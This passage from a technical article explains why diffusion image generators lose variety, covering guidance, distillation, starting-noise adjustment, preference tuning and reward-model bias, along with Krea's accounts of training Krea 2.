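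Researchers tested the explanation with a sampler that used the exact posterior mean and variance. At each step, it added noise with that variance. They then made the noise fixed instead of random, so that similar inputs received similar noise. On a mixture of ten clusters, the samples stayed on real clusters but covered fewer of them, as they did when the researchers increased the guidance scale in a trained pair.

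A more realistic version used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each blurred into a small bell curve, with errors as similar to each other as those of real EDM2 networks. The samples were about as probable as real ones, with a relative likelihood of 0.91, but their coverage of the 1,000 pictures was only 0.47 times that of real samples. In this artificial setting, shared errors were enough to roughly halve the variety without producing many bad samples.

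The rule also measures variance across noised pictures with many different captions, so it does not ensure diversity among pictures for the same caption. Those pictures could become more alike while pictures for different captions became more distinct, and the overall variance would still match.

On this account, incomplete learning contributes to the loss of variety, because two perfect networks trained on the same task would make the same predictions, leaving no difference for autoguidance to enlarge. The account doesn't cover the effect of the information in the prompt, as Backour and colleagues acknowledge. The bell-curve example above shows that this information can narrow the output even when the networks make no errors.

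### Pictures grown from zero noise

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, predict which pictures guidance will favour. In their model, the pictures for a prompt form several clusters of the same shape, all equally far from a common centre. The unprompted network is less accurate, so it models them as a single bell curve at that centre.

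Guidance with scale w then has two effects. It moves each cluster w times as far from the centre, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes that cluster. It also favours pictures that grow from starting noise close to zero. The guided steps would be exactly right for the stretched clusters if the sampler started from noise with w times the usual variance. But the sampler starts from ordinary noise, which fills only the middle of that wider noise. Compared with the stretched clusters, a picture's probability therefore changes by a factor proportional to

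exp(−(w − 1)‖z‖² / 2w),

where z is the starting noise that leads to it, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary noise.

For example, suppose 60% of cats are white, in a cluster around +3, and 40% are black, in a cluster around −3, each with a variance of 1. Because paths never cross, black cats come from the lowest 40% of the wider noise, which lies below −0.253√w. Without guidance, 40% of the starting values fall below this boundary. At w = 7.5 the boundary moves to −0.69, and the share of black cats drops to 24%. At w = 12 it is 19%. White cats gain because a starting value of exactly zero always leads to a white cat.

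Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the concentration around this central picture has a limit, because (w − 1)/2w never exceeds ½. Despite this limit, a cluster can still keep shrinking. In the cat example, the share of black cats keeps falling, to 0.6% at a scale of 100, because the noise that leads to them lies farther and farther out. The proof also assumes that the unprompted bell curve is no wider than a single cluster, an assumption Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. In the earlier example, where the unprompted curve had twice the variance of the prompted one, stronger guidance reduced the variance without limit.

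The researchers looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 klein 9B and two ImageNet models, using 10,000 pictures for each prompt and guidance scale. They grouped the unguided pictures into clusters and tracked each cluster as the scale rose. The clusters moved away from the unprompted average but showed no net movement in randomly chosen directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers defined each cluster's direction by where the cluster was at a scale of 12, which makes some movement along it almost certain. The shape of the clusters is a better test. The model predicts that samples lean back toward the middle, and they did.

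The most direct test used FLUX.2 klein 9B and prompts with two likely results, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. The researchers generated 512 pictures per prompt at each scale and had a vision-language model sort them. Starting from zero noise often produced damaged pictures, so they removed only the coarse part of the noise, which sets the layout. They made eight pictures this way and, if all eight showed the same result, used that result as the prediction.

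For the five highlighted prompts, the predicted result became more common as the guidance scale rose, though the other result didn't disappear. These prompts had the largest increases among those that started out nearly even, so they show that the effect exists but not how strong it usually is. A stricter test would also start with a complete prediction for every prompt, including those for which the eight pictures disagreed.

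Guidance exaggerates features, which may help explain why the house style is so vivid. Neither limited capacity nor squared error explains this well. If pictures generated with a prompt tend to be somewhat more colourful than pictures generated without one, guidance will make them more colourful still. Pfrommer and colleagues note that high guidance scales can saturate pixel values. It is less clear that guidance would also make lighting dramatic or people beautiful.

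### The most probable picture

All-zero noise has the highest probability density of any starting point, but a sampler almost never draws anything close to it. A starting point with 4,096 random values of variance 1 almost always lies about √4,096, or 64, from zero. There is so much more space at that distance than near zero that it outweighs the higher density near zero.

Pictures can behave in the same way. If each pixel in a patch of grass varies independently around mid-green, following a bell curve, the most probable patch is a perfectly even green, though real grass never looks like that. A sampler that only produced the most probable pictures would remove texture and leave something more like a cartoon.

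Karras and colleagues describe a technique that multiplies the slope of the log-density by a constant at every step, which pushes each sample toward higher density. Unlike autoguidance, it does not use a second network for comparison. They report that the resulting images tend to have less variation, oversimplified details and monotonous texture. In their two-dimensional test, the technique left the outer branches of the data empty, while autoguidance still produced samples there. Images can therefore come out smooth and similar because sampling favours high density, even if the network has learned the texture.

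### Distillation into a few steps

Guidance doubles the computation in every sampling step, which gives developers another reason to distil a generator into a second network, the student, that takes only one to four steps. SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell are widely used examples.

A one-step student resembles the one-shot networks that produced blur, but its task can be easier. If a deterministic teacher supplies the finished picture for each starting noise, each input has only one right answer, and minimizing squared error doesn't require averaging. But two nearly identical starting noises can lead to very different pictures. In the 60/40 cat example without guidance, starting values just above the dividing line lead to white cats, and values just below it lead to black cats. A student that can't represent such an abrupt change will return grey cats near the line. Limited capacity and squared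 error would then cause the averaging together.

Many developers add another training objective to keep the pictures sharp. SDXL-Turbo uses adversarial diffusion distillation, while other methods minimise reverse KL. Both objectives can let the student drop modes. Pfrommer and colleagues note that developers commonly distil guided samplers, so the student inherits any bias that guidance introduced. Turning off guidance in the student can't remove that bias, because it is now part of the network.

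In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) measured how much four pictures generated from the same prompt varied. The Vendi score averaged 2.00 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.01 for FLUX.1 schnell, out of a maximum of 4. Astolfi and colleagues had also found SDXL-Turbo much less diverse than the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. Neither study compared a generator before and after distillation with everything else held fixed, so it is uncertain how much distillation itself contributes to the low diversity.

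### Recovering variety without retraining

Harrington and colleagues then tested whether the distilled networks could still produce the missing variety. They changed only the starting noise, keeping each network and prompt the same. Their program generated four pictures, scored them for variety and quality, calculated which small changes to the noise would raise the scores, and repeated the process. It also kept the overall strength of the noise close to normal.

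An existing method, included for comparison, starts from 64 ordinary random draws and selects four that differ. The table gives the results for simple prompts from GenEval. The perceptual difference and the Vendi score both measure variety, and the last column is a model's estimate of how highly people would rate the pictures.

| Generator | Starting noise | Vendi score | Perceptual difference | Estimated rating |
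|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Four random draws | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Four selected from 64 | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Adjusted | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Four random draws | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Four selected from 64 | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Adjusted | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

The perfect Vendi score of 4.00 overstates the improvement, because Harrington and colleagues adjusted the noise to increase variety in DINOv2 features and then calculated the score from the same features. A score of 4.00 would mean that the four pictures have nothing in common, which can't be true of pictures of the same object. Perceptual difference, measured with a model that the adjustment did not use, rose by 74% for SDXL-Turbo and 45% for FLUX.1 schnell. The estimated rating is less independent, because the researchers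 also adjusted the noise to raise it.

Selecting from 64 draws is in some ways a more informative test than adjusting the noise, because it uses noise that the generator would receive in normal use. The unusual pictures were therefore already possible but rare. The adjusted noise may be something random sampling would almost never produce, and it shows only that the network can make the pictures. In either case, a lack of capacity cannot explain why these particular pictures were missing from the usual set of four.

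Most of the adjustment affected the coarse part of the noise, the slow changes in brightness and colour across the picture. Harrington and colleagues tried strengthening this part from the start, without any further adjustment. The Vendi score rose only slightly, from 2.00 to 2.14 for SDXL-Turbo and from 2.01 to 2.21 for FLUX.1 schnell. Pfrommer and colleagues instead removed coarse noise in FLUX.2 klein. As they removed more of it, the pictures moved toward one standard, centred composition. The few values that describe the coarse noise thus seem to determine much of the variety between seeds.

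Kwon and colleagues instead modified the network's internal features, whose spatial average varied little between seeds. Their method multiplies this average by about 0.2 to 0.5 during the first 15% to 20% of sampling. It leaves the rest of the features unchanged and adds almost no computing time.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 on ImageNet labels, the method raised recall from 0.26 to 0.65, while only lowering the guidance scale to 2 raised it to 0.51. Both reduced precision from 0.86 with the default settings to about 0.81. The method raised the Vendi score to 2.33, or to 2.50 when the layer being changed was varied. It also raised recall and the Vendi score in FLUX.1-dev and SANA1.5, though it lowered precision in both on ImageNet labels. Some of the missing variety therefore remains available after training, but lowering guidance alone doesn't recover it.

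Kwon and colleagues blame the shared average partly on squared error. Their method's success doesn't prove this, since a similar change to an autoregressive generator also made its pictures more varied. That success is still evidence against the idea that a network has lost every alternative layout because it lacks capacity. But ImageNet labels and GenEval prompts describe common things, not rare styles. Harrington and colleagues also increased variety for detailed prompts averaging 67 words, but they did not test whether changing the noise could bring back a rare artistic style.

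## Preference tuning and data selection: experiments and developers' accounts

Preference tuning changes the trained network itself, unlike changes to guidance and starting noise. It usually relies on a reward model, a program trained on people's choices to score pictures. The generator produces pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Tuning doesn't change the generator's size or architecture, so if the generator produced many styles before tuning and only one afterwards, a lack of capacity is not the reason.

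### One score for each picture

Suppose a generator produces snapshots, studio portraits and ink drawings for a portrait prompt, each a third of the time. The reward model gives them average scores of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69. It scores each picture separately, so variety doesn't raise the score, even if many users would like to see all three styles. The average score is highest when the generator produces only studio portraits, although this raises it only from 0.703 to 0.72.

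Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how training reaches that point. If w_k is the share of pictures in style k and r_k is the style's average score, the share changes at the rate

dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − r̄),

where r̄ is the average score of everything the generator draws. Snapshots score slightly below the average, so their share shrinks from the start. As studio portraits spread, r̄ rises toward 0.72 and the other styles fall further behind. After 100 units of training time, 84% of the pictures are studio portraits, and after 200 units 98% are. A rare style can win in the same way. If the generator had begun with 10% studio portraits, 60% snapshots and 30% ink drawings, studio portraits would still make up about 90% after 200 units. The equation is an idealisation, since real styles overlap and their average scores change during training.

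A popular tuning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also hides how small the differences in score are. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With one picture in each style, this gives about −0.27 for the snapshot, 1.34 for the studio portrait and −1.07 for the ink drawing. Scores of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.40 would give the same three numbers, although the gaps between them are ten times as large.

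Developers can hold the generator back with a penalty for leaving the original model. Training then maximises

Σ w_k r_k − β KL(w‖w₀),

where w₀ contains the original shares and β sets the strength of the penalty. If every picture in a style gets that style's average score, the best shares are proportional to w₀ₖ exp(r_k/β).

| Strength of penalty (β) | Snapshots | Studio portraits | Ink drawings |
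|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.1 | 32.0% | 39.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.01 | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Any penalty keeps all three styles in principle, but a weak one leaves two of them rare. The penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which limits how much dropping a style can add to it. Dropping two of three equally common styles adds a penalty of β ln 3, or about 0.011 when β is 0.01. Drawing only studio portraits raises the average score by 0.017, which is more than the penalty.

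### Variety lost and regained

Liu and colleagues tested two remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. The first is a bonus for unusual pictures. A program groups similar-looking pictures for each prompt and gives each picture a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures for the prompt and n is the number in that picture's group. If 12 out of 16 pictures are studio portraits and 4 are ink drawings, the bonus is 1.15 for a studio portrait and 2 for an ink drawing. They multiplied the bonus by 0.7 before adding it to the score, so the ink drawing would gain 0.59 on the studio portrait, far more than the 0.03 by which it trails in the example.

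The second remedy moves the penalty to the start of sampling. Liu and colleagues made pictures share their first few steps and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual penalty is weakest in the early steps because its formula divides by the variance of the noise the sampler adds, which is largest then. They removed that division and applied the penalty only to the first four steps.

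The table compares ordinary GRPO with the version with both remedies. Perceptual difference comes from DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two pictures look to people. FID here measures how much the tuned generator's pictures differ from the original generator's.

| Generator and reward model | Difference, ordinary | Difference, with remedies | FID from original, ordinary | FID from original, with remedies |
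|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

Variety rose by 14% to 19%, and the quality scores stayed level or improved slightly. Each pair used the same network and reward model, so the difference must come from how training used the reward model's scores.

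The experiment probably overstates the gain, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues used DreamSim both to group the pictures for the bonus and to measure the result. The ordinary version also had no penalty, because they found that the usual one slowed the improvement in quality too much. The table omits the untuned generators, so it doesn't show what fraction of the original variety the remedies saved. The training curves show variety falling during tuning, but more slowly with the remedies.

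Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score a whole set of pictures instead. They decide in advance which kinds of picture they want, then add up the best score in the set for each kind. A second studio portrait therefore adds almost nothing to the total, while the first ink drawing adds a lot.

If each picture belongs to exactly one kind, and kind d has probability q_d, the expected number of kinds in a set of k pictures is

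Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k].

If the three portrait styles have equal shares, a set of four pictures contains 2.4 styles on average. With the shares that a penalty of 0.01 produces, it contains 1.5. At those shares, a small increase in the share of ink drawings would raise the average over 200 times as much as the same increase in studio portraits. A set of one picture (k = 1) always contains one style, so scoring pictures individually does not reward variety.

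Onoda and colleagues first tried this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven kinds of colouring, such as red, cool or dark, which a fixed rule measures from the pixels. They generated 12 pictures per prompt, took the best score for each colouring, and averaged those scores. The original generator scored 0.236. Ordinary GRPO, which applied the same colour scores to one picture at a time, scored 0.227, and the new method scored 0.370.

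They then tuned the generator to vary people's apparent race and tested it on 200 occupations not seen in training. Their fairness score is 0 if everyone appears to belong to the same one of five racial groups and 1 if all five are equally common. The original generator scored 0.286, ordinary GRPO 0.285 and the new method 0.644, as measured by a vision-language model not used in training. The pictures' PickScore rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793, so the extra variety didn't lower quality by that measure.

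In these tests, ordinary GRPO barely reduced variety, which suggests that the amount lost depends on what the reward model favours. The new method is also biased. Without a penalty, its ideal result is an equal share for every listed kind, however common each is in the training pictures or the world. It does nothing for unlisted kinds.

### Reward models that mark down unusual pictures

The worked example assumed that the reward model slightly prefers one style. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how strong such preferences are when they conflict with the user's request. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to ask for traits that guidelines for human raters call bad, such as poor lighting, low detail or an unhappy mood. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite, then gave reward models the rewritten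 caption and checked which picture scored higher.

A large vision-language model labelled which picture fitted the request better, and its labels agreed closely with people's judgments. BLIP and CLIP, in the table's first two rows, match pictures with text and were not trained on preferences. Several of the reward models are modified versions of them.

| Model | Chose the picture that fitted the request |
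|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 97% |
| CLIP-L | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. Trouble understanding the captions can't be the main reason, since older models without preference training did well. Guo and colleagues point out that HPSv3 finds pictures with general appeal, as its developers intended. The problem arises when a developer uses its scores to train a generator that should also follow instructions.

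The way HPSv3's developers collected their data may contribute to the drift. Nearly 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40 years old. To qualify, each had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs of pictures for which the raters' agreement gave more than 95% confidence. These rules remove careless answers, but they also remove pictures that people honestly disagree about, which probably include unconventional ones.

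The preference extends to mood. Guo and colleagues made pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the caption described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. The figures were 32% and 79% for fear, and 44% and 95% for sadness.

The researchers also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate grain, blur or extreme exposure, and had a generator make a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the input specified that the user wanted the unconventional look. Around 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. The paintings' average was below that of most modern image generators, but this comparison is loose because the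 generators drew different subjects. The photographs and their clean versions had matching subjects and descriptions.

Guo and colleagues tested whether these preferences carry over to the generators by measuring how far each generator's HPSv3 score fell when the prompt changed from the ordinary caption to the unconventional one. Because HPSv3 gives lower scores to unconventional looks, a large fall suggests that the generator followed the unconventional prompt.

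| Generator | Further tuning | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 3.17 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal and match with the prompt | 1.11 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 5.18 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | General appeal | 2.78 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 4.93 |

Tuning for appeal greatly reduced how much the pictures changed, while tuning to follow instructions had little effect. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux, which its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, failed to produce a picture that fitted the unconventional request better. But the PickScore version of Stable Diffusion did not fail significantly more often than the original, even though its pictures changed less, and Playground 2.5, a relative of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for beauty, showed about the same fall as Stable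 Diffusion XL.

These tests measure how well a generator follows prompts rather than how varied its images are, but a generator that can't leave its usual style on request is unlikely to leave it by chance. The tests also suggest why that style is attractive, since HPSv3 directly rewards turning an angry face into a pleasant one.

### DALL-E 2 and Midjourney v6

Raters may also prefer a style in a single picture that they wouldn't want in every picture. The essay that compares DALL-E 2 with later generators makes this argument by analogy with televisions in a shop. Shops set the screens as bright and colourful as possible because shoppers comparing them side by side pick the brightest. Similarly, a rater comparing two pictures will tend to choose the one with more colour and detail. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices then pushes every picture toward strong colour and fine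 detail.

The essay compares a few hundred pictures its author generated with DALL-E 2 and Midjourney v6. DALL-E 2 used colour in more surprising ways, usually kept to one subject and interpreted open-ended prompts inventively. Midjourney filled every part of the picture with detail, used colour more uniformly and took prompts literally. The essay attributes much of this difference to preference tuning, which DALL-E 2 never had. It argues that an untuned generator copies the proportions in its training data, so that if 2% of waterfall photographs contain a rainbow, 2% of the generated ones do too, and that tuning makes the generator add whatever raters reward.

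The author admits the comparison isn't rigorous, and chose the twelve DALL-E 2 pictures shown from a much larger batch. The other two differences the essay lists, in training data and in the use of a latent space, could also explain the contrast. The claim about rainbows describes an ideal, since even an untuned network can get the proportions wrong. But the argument about side-by-side choices doesn't depend on the comparison, and the HPSv3 results are consistent with that argument.

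### Krea's explanation of the "AI look"

Krea, a company that sells image generation, has built much of its marketing on the complaint that image generators drift toward an average style. When it launched its Krea 2 models, it described the usual output of other generators as "polished, safe, and nice" (Krea, 2026). Krea's accounts include details that few developers publish, but the company has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors, and most of the accounts are based on experience rather than measurements.

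*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes Krea's report on an earlier generator, FLUX.1 Krea. In the report, Krea partly blames LAION Aesthetics, a program many developers use to select attractive training pictures. Krea found it biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. These traits match common descriptions of the AI look.

A biased filter can change the training data a great deal. Suppose 90% of the portraits in a collection are snapshots and 10% are studio portraits, and the filter keeps 5% of the snapshots and 50% of the studio portraits. Studio portraits then make up 53% of what remains. A network that matched the filtered collection perfectly would generate more studio portraits than snapshots, even though neither its capacity nor its loss was at fault.

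Krea also objects to pooling the tastes of many people. Its example is one user who loves fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A generator tuned on both users' ratings suits neither. This could happen if each user rates their own favourite style 1.0, the other's favourite 0 and a bland third style 0.6, making the averages 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A generator that maximises the average rating will draw the bland style every time, although it is nobody's favourite. Pooling does less harm for spelling or anatomy, where there is a right answer.

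Krea's solution was to tune FLUX.1 Krea toward its own taste. Krea started from an untuned FLUX network supplied by Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX. According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's report, Krea uses mode collapse deliberately. In its view, the first round of training should cover as many kinds of picture as possible, and tuning should then narrow them to the ones the developer wants. Fewer than a million pictures were enough for the tuning.

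Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes a new generator as more realistic and diverse and reports that people liked it as much as the company's own closed model, but it gives no figures for diversity. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* compares FLUX.1 Krea with an OpenAI generator on three prompts, which a language model wrote from photographs, and finds Krea's pictures less shiny. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three prompts and one person's judgment. In the clearest case, a portrait, the article criticizes the blurred background in OpenAI's version, but the prompt had asked for a "soft bokeh effect", which means a blurred background.

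Guo and colleagues, who have no financial ties to the companies, provide better evidence. When the prompt asked for an unconventional look, FLUX.1 Krea's score fell by 4.37, the largest drop among the FLUX versions they tested. Its architecture is compatible with that of FLUX.1-dev, so a difference in design is unlikely to explain the larger drop. But the two models differ in both their untuned starting points and their tuning, and either could be the cause.

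### Choosing the training pictures for Krea 2

When Krea trained Krea 2 from scratch, researcher Sangwu Lee and colleagues used quality and aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, not to show the network more of the attractive ones, because they reasoned that motion blur and softness can be artistic choices. In AI Engineer's recorded talk *Training Krea 2* (2026), Lee gives the example of pictures from old cathode-ray televisions, which a standard filter would reject for their low resolution even though some users want that look. The team also grouped similar pictures and sampled from the groups so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They checked the captions for about five million concepts from Wikipedia and gave priority to pictures of rare concepts.

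Krea removed all AI-generated pictures from the first round of training. In its experience, even a small proportion biases the generator, because synthetic pictures are easier to learn. Lee calls them "sticky" in the talk and says that a generator trained on them takes on the recognisable look of the one that made them. It is plausible that they are easier to learn, because if one generator's pictures for a caption vary little, the posterior mean is close to any one of them, and a network can quickly reach a low squared error on them. But Krea presents the effect as an observation from training, not as the result of comparing generators trained with and without synthetic pictures.

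Krea has still used synthetic pictures at some stages. According to the summary of its FLUX.1 Krea report, the company added pictures from Krea 1, an earlier generator, during fine-tuning, which helped keep the results stable. It also began Krea 2's preference tuning with synthetic pairs of pictures, then used only its own staff's judgments in a second stage.

Lee describes one fault that came from the captions, not from beauty or synthetic pictures. Many training photographs showed a framed painting on a white wall, but the captioning program described only the painting. The generator correctly learned this connection between captions and pictures, so it put a white wall around any painting that a user requested. Krea removed such pictures or used fewer of them. Other defaults could arise in the same way when captions omit something that most of the pictures share.

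Lee and colleagues also report that early versions of Krea 2 often had excessive saturation and problems with texture, which fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set of attractive pictures helped to correct. Some of the garish colour was evidently there before preference tuning began, which counts against blaming preference tuning for the whole house style. The training data need not be the source either, since strong guidance can also saturate colours.

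Preference tuning of Krea 2 ran into a different problem. Lee and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the network pairs of pictures and widens the gap between the probability of the preferred picture and that of the rejected one, relative to the original network. They noticed that the network often widened the gap by making both pictures less likely. If the preferred picture's relative probability drops from 1 to 0.8 and the rejected one's from 1 to 0.2, the gap has widened, but the lost probability has gone to pictures that nobody rated. This led to visible artefacts, and the team added another term to the loss to limit the drift.

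Guidance was turned off in the final stage, reinforcement learning. Unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore build some of the effects of guidance into the network, so turning guidance down afterwards would not necessarily undo them.

Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes the larger version of Krea 2 as more than twice the size of Medium, with rawer, more textured and more flexible pictures. It also says that Large had softer post-training. The difference in the pictures could therefore come from the size, the lighter tuning or both, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

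### Prompt expansion

Krea 2 also has a prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a short prompt as a detailed description for the generator. The generator was trained mostly on long captions, so it makes better pictures from long prompts. Given "a horse in a field", the expander has to fill in the light, the angle and the medium, which the user left open. If it fills them in the same way every time, the pictures will look alike even if the generator can produce varied ones.

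Lee and colleagues first trained the expander on pairs of short and long captions. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring the expander on the quality of the pictures its descriptions produced and on how well it kept to the original request. They warn that an expander trained this way can learn a single safe style. To prevent this, they added a reward for differences between the pictures produced from several expansions of the same prompt.

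When Krea tried to phase this reward out, the pictures quickly became less varied once its weight got too small, so Krea kept it active throughout training. Krea doesn't say how much variety was lost. This is still the closest thing to an experiment in its accounts, because the drop followed a change to one setting. The result also shows that preference scores can narrow a product's pictures through the prompts, without any change to the image generator.

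### The case for tuning

Krea tunes its own generators heavily, despite its complaints about other companies' results. It describes the untuned version of Krea 2 as diverse and highly malleable, and recommends it as a starting point for fine-tuning. But according to the summary of the FLUX.1 Krea report, untuned generators can't produce beautiful pictures reliably, though they can produce them.

Suppose an untuned generator makes a good picture half the time, and a tuned one makes a good picture 95% of the time, always in the same style. Someone who wants a single picture is much better off with the tuned generator. Someone willing to look through four pictures from the untuned generator has a 94% chance of finding a good one, and may have several styles to choose from. Lee draws the same distinction in the talk. He considers the dependable generators from the large companies an excellent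 solution for a poster or a birthday card, but says a creative studio that doesn't yet know what it wants needs variety and quick results.

Lee suggests that the large companies narrow the range of images their generators produce to make them more reliable, since the safest way to draw a person is to put "the most boring average person" in the centre of the frame. He illustrates this with four varied burning skulls from Krea 2 above four that look alike from an OpenAI generator. Four pictures from each generator, chosen by a competitor, can't show how large the difference is, and Lee doesn't know how the other companies train their generators.

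Tuning also narrows the range of images in a useful way, by removing faults. Krea 2's reward models check spelling, anatomy and whether the picture contains what the user asked for. When Krea rewarded only beauty and agreement with the prompt, the generator could learn to make pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers or distorted text, so the team trained another reward model to catch these errors.

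According to the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, the loss of variety persists because the benefit of tuning is obvious in the first picture a user sees, while the harm shows only across many pictures. Developers may therefore regard the loss as a minor nuisance or even as desirable. Guo and colleagues accept that pleasing the majority is a reasonable default, but object when that default overrides an explicit request. They point to Google's Nano Banana, whose pictures changed more than those of any other generator in their test when the prompt asked for an unconventional look. It also makes conventionally attractive pictures when asked, so a generator can have a polished default and still offer other styles.
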